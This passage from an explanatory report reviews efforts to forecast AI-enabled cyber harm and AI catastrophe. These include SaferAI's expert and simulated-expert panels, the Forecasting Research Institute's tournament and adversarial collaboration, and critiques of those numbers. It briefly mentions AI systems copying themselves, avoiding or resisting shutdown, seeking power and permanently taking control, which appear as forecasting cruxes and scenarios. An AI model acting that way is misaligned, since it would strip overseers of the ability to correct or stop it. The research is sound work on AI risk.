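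| | Without AI | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Second count | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product (attacks per year) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |
| Increase | | 6 times | 4 times | 79 times |

The paper labels the first count as attackers and the second as attempts per attacker. The labels are probably reversed, since SaferAI's workshop notes refer to 200 attackers, but this doesn't affect the product. Multiplying medians gives only a rough guide to the total, but the comparison still undermines the idea that language models are generally cautious estimators. SaferAI's simulated experts were more cautious than the humans, and the Opus 4.1 panel was far bolder. Both newer panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but derived very different numbers from them.

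In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of human experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The ransomware results come from a single group of nine, so another group might have produced a noticeably different total.

#### A question with two meanings

The repeat also exposed a badly worded question. Experts had to estimate the average ransom from a successful attack. Their worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question could therefore mean the average payment among victims who pay, $550,000, or the average over all successful attacks:

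0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

The human panel estimated the ransom when a victim pays, as SaferAI intended. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average across all victims, including those who don't pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert began within 6% of $550,000 for the weakest AI. The ambiguity matters because the model already has a step for whether the victim pays, so an estimate that includes the payment rate counts it twice and cuts the ransom by 70%.

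Discussion made the error worse in one panel. Only one Opus 4.1 persona read the question as intended, and it answered $575,000. After the summary showed that one answer was notably higher than the rest, this persona called itself an outlier and lowered its answer to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others were using a different definition. Answers in a Delphi study can therefore converge because the only participant who understood the question moved toward the others.

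The repeat took about 11 minutes for each language model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. At that price, a team could test a draft questionnaire on simulated experts and fix the ambiguous questions before registering the plan and approaching human experts. The team should base its fixes on the simulated experts' reasons, not the totals, because otherwise it could use the test to tune the result.

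It is less clear how far to trust the simulated estimates. Lorenz and Fritz also asked panels to predict how well particular AI agents had scored on hacking benchmarks, given the other agents' scores. For the two main models, the predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, but the true score fell inside the stated ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting an agent's score from other agents' scores is also much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

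### Which factors drive the results

SaferAI divided the increase in harm among the four factors by comparing the logarithms of their multipliers. In the fictitious cyber model, AI multiplies attackers by 1.2, attempts by 1.5, the success rate by 1.6 and damage by 1.1. The success rate's share of the increase is:

log 1.6 / log (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.1) ≈ 41%

Attempts account for 35%, attackers for 16% and damage for 8%. In SaferAI's models, no factor dominated across the nine scenarios, though attempts per attacker never had the largest share.

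A separate calculation measured how much the distribution of total harm would change if someone learned the true value of one factor. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so researchers could not remove most of it by measuring only one.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, but considers the models useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. Comparisons are safer to rely on than totals, but the narrow ranges distort them too, because they lowered the estimates for some scenarios and not others. Eight of the nine scenarios also rest on simulated experts alone. A defender who moved money from espionage to phishing because of these results might be responding partly to the shape of a distribution rather than to a difference in risk. The reason behind the phishing estimate, that AI already writes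 convincing personalised emails, is a stronger basis for concern than the estimate itself.

### Asking experts for the total

A critic of SaferAI's approach suggested skipping the steps and instead describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail, then asking how much annual damage they expect. Experts who estimate the total directly can allow for things the model omits. For example, attacks may multiply once they become profitable, and firms may spend more on defence after the first heavy losses. Two experts could agree on every number in the model and still disagree about the total because only one expects firms to react. The model has no input for that reaction, so their agreement on the steps would hide this disagreement.

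SaferAI's staff replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. They also worried that experts who give only a total may be imagining different events. One might picture attacks on hospitals and another ordinary extortion, and nobody would know why their answers differed. A single total also doesn't show which defence to improve. But the staff conceded that their models are static, and said they could not be sure that the gain from narrow questions remains once the estimates are multiplied together.

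*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports direct estimates of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert answered 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI systems gained several specified abilities. The direct questions thus gave an estimate of those abilities' overall effect, a fivefold increase in risk, from a panel five times the size of SaferAI's. These two figures don't show whether the experts expect more attempts or more successful ones.

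A model can also divide a risk into just a few parts. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, divides the risk from self-spreading malware into three: whether attackers are able to build it, whether they want to, and how much damage would follow. The main bottleneck it identifies is finding flaws that let a worm spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI surveyed experts and forecasters in 2025 using an interim version of the report. An expert estimating three parts rather than ten has more room to consider how defenders would respond, but each part is harder to estimate.

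None of this settles which approach is more accurate. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with another that uses networks of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds, but they leave such questions open. A fair test would randomly assign experts to estimate either the steps or the total for the same kind of attack over the coming year, then compare both results with recorded losses. SaferAI's staff would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct totals to find unrealistic parts of the long model, but they have lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts. If they do collect both, they should register the long model before they see the direct totals. A team that already knows those totals could adjust the steps to match them, which would make the agreement worthless as a check.

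## Structured disagreement between forecasters about AI catastrophe

SaferAI's nine human experts made estimates, met online to discuss them, and then revised them. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised much longer debates. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. In 2023 it recruited some of the tournament's sceptics to argue with people who were far more worried about AI. In both exercises, the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began.

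### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. It had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Experts worked in teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters.
3. The organisers combined the two kinds of forecaster in mixed teams.
4. Participants read the arguments of another team and gave their final answers.

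The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written reasons as well as for accuracy. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for long-run questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. This method assumes that careful people tend to get closer to the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully too. But it does not reward a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong.

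For the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median probabilities:

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more, a 48-fold difference.

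Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. Some readers blamed how the organisers ran the tournament. One superforecaster complained that the persuasion stages spread people's effort over 59 questions, and another participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. The two groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. About 42% of the experts had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

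Another reader noticed that four of the seven earlier forecasts listed in the background material on AI risk were exactly 5%. People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen. The organisers found signs of a much larger effect of this kind when they surveyed the public.

### How the wording changed the public's answers

The organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humans would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, they first showed people ten examples of probabilities, then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning during one's life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president.

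| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million concerns extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Asking for a percentage may lead people to answer between 1 and 99, while an example about presidents may lead them to give odds of one in millions. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to four versions of the survey, with and without the examples in each format.

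The median for AI as a share of the median for all causes changed much less. It was 40% in one survey and 50% in the other. People may have had a rough idea of how AI compares with other threats but no idea how large any of them was.

An institute employee, speaking personally, expected the wording to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A smaller effect is likely, but even one a thousand times weaker would lower an estimate by a factor of about 600. Repeating the experiment with experts would show how much their 3% estimate depends on the percentage format.

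### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

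The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which could happen in three ways:

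- Humans go extinct.
- The world economy shrinks to less than $1 trillion a year and stays there for at least a million years.
- The human population falls below one million and stays there for at least a million years.

This study's definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's. It excludes a scenario in which AI systems permanently take control but leave billions of people alive and the economy running, which Carlsmith would probably count as an existential catastrophe.

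For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants wrote on a shared forum and held one-to-one video calls, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The organisers moderated about 35 of the calls.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
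| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three might have made the same change without speaking to a sceptic. A comparison group that followed the news but did not take part in the debate could have separated the effect of the news from the effect of the debate.

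Such stubbornness is not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

#### How the organisers scored a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's mind. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030. They chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four for closer study.

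For each question, forecasters gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and their estimate of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the estimate each forecaster should have if the answer was no. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts catastrophe at 25%, thinks there is a 20% chance of a yes, and would lower the estimate to 6.2% after one. A no should then raise the estimate to:

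(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 ≈ 29.7%

A crux's "value of information" is the amount by which its answer would be expected to change one person's belief. The organisers compared it with the value of asking an oracle whether AI will in fact cause a catastrophe. A standard way to do this uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

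The concerned forecaster starts with an entropy of 0.811. The answer would reduce this to 0.769 on average, removing about 5% of the uncertainty, while the oracle would remove all of it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that at least half of each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as the oracle.

A dramatic event can score zero on this measure. One sceptic, called Eve in the study, saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack of the kind described in one question would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not that happened, so the Forecasting Research Institute gave the question a value of zero for Eve. An event that would greatly change someone's mind also scores poorly if that person thinks it is very unlikely.

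Another score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much the answer to a question would change the gap between two people's forecasts. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

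#### Why one question could not close the gap

The following invented example shows why the reduction is so small:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 60% | 10% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 |
| Risk if METR does not | 17.5% | 0.5% | 17 |

The expected gap is 21.5 points if METR has a 60% chance of finding the abilities, and about 17.8 if it has a 10% chance. Both are below 24 because the two people disagree about what METR will find. If they agreed on that chance, the expected gap could not shrink, since each person's present estimate is already the average of their two possible future ones. A near-term crux can therefore narrow a disagreement only to the extent that people expect different things in the near term. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters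 had often agreed about short-term developments in AI.

The measure also misses some changes in the forecasters' estimates. If METR finds the abilities in this example, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, but the gap in percentage points grows slightly.

The two groups' strongest cruxes mostly differed. Concerned participants would learn most from the progress of alignment research, while sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or a demonstration of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and most progress in AI abilities did not score highly for either group. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Such changes may reflect good new evidence, but a group whose members all wait for one another will respond to it slowly.

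The 5% may understate how much anyone could learn by 2030. The organisers did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, and most of the scores depend on ten-minute answers. The two sides may also have pictured different events. On a question about AI resisting shutdown, for example, a concerned forecaster may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically meets the definition.

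#### Disagreements beyond 2030

Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

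According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap, because the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% and 1%.

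The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of several bad outcomes from AI would occur within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Because the organisers had changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes, these answers don't establish that the groups mostly disagree about timing. The organisers would need to vary one at a time to find out which change brought the answers closer.

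The groups also differed in their deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader suggested that this trust followed from their position, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of the argument for AI catastrophe to persuade good forecasters is evidence against it.

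Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well. But even after two months of organised debate, the sceptics' summary left out an important argument, the first on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right, several of them unlikely. Soares had made the same point about Carlsmith's premises. The sceptics' own list included the opposite claim, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

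### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
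|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But they are far from independent, because fast progress in language models affected all four.

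The experts' lead did not extend to the other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the superforecasters came closer on two examples. For one, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur.

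Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so readers can't use it to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI results weaken one reason for low estimates, the belief that recent progress was mostly hype. But much of the disagreement is about whether very capable systems would harm people, and the results provide much less evidence on that.

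Forecasters have since done better on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts from a different survey with actual results. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But on Cybench, the hacking test that SaferAI used, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

In its later study of biological risk, mentioned in the previous section, the institute separated out the effect of particular AI abilities. It has also planned a longitudinal panel on AI progress, which would question the same experts repeatedly. Outsiders could then tell whether a median had moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered. They could not tell this from Good Judgment's second round on Carlsmith's premises.

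Some other tournament questions resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also wants to learn whether the people who do best on these medium-range questions hold different views on long-term risk.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

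In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government needs to justify a burdensome policy to the people it burdens, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly. A probability can help only if someone can explain where it came from, and they see three ways to do so.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe rely on personal judgment because two other ways of estimating risk don't work well here. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are weak evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but there is no comparable theory of technology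 and politics. Relying on judgment, the tournament's forecasters gave estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record, our usual reason for trusting someone's judgment, provides almost no evidence of how well they estimate very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ only for events less likely than that, which barely affects their scores. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, and about a trillion under one based on squared errors, but the tournament had only 172 questions.

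They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. This argument applies poorly to extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty, and the tournament scored its long-run questions by a different rule.

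Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose, because trained forecasters have beaten experts in earlier research. The tournament's later results don't support that preference, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores or effects on jobs, because these can soon be checked, and they praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning. They object to numbers that circulate without reasoning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Few of those people would have known which outcome or deadline a figure referred to.

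#### What forecasters say in reply

Before the tournament began, its organisers acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Karger has since defended the tournament's estimates as a point of reference. Experts and accurate forecasters may both be wrong, but people who know their estimates can say whether they are more or less worried than those groups, and what they think those groups have missed.

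A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty about AI risk also weakens the essay's case against restricting AI development. The essay claims that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about that. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a political principle and does not make their own prediction more reliable. Their advice to prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible is easier to accept, though the reader also wanted those policies to work if the risk is high.

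Another reader asked what forecasters assume about human action when they estimate the probability of catastrophe. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity is lower if we expect people to deflect it, but that would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. Three concerned participants in the 2023 study lowered their estimates because they expected more regulation. If a government then decided not to regulate because the estimates had fallen, the reason for lowering them would no longer hold. A forecast meant to guide policy should therefore give the risk with and without the policy.

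### Whether the debates validated a number

Neither exercise produced a good reason to prefer 20% to 0.12%. Agreement would not have shown that an estimate was correct either. If both groups had ended at 3%, they might have done so because of a good argument, tiredness or a wish to get along.

The debates were much better at showing where the two sides disagree. The sceptics in this group gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, so they did not doubt that AI would become very capable, as an outsider could reasonably have guessed before 2023. A more relevant difference is that the two sides' median dates for AI becoming the main force in the world are four centuries apart. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's six premises also disagreed with him mainly about what happens after people build dangerous systems. The two results partly support each other, although some of the same people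 may have taken part in both.

Knowing where people disagree can be enough for some decisions. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold.
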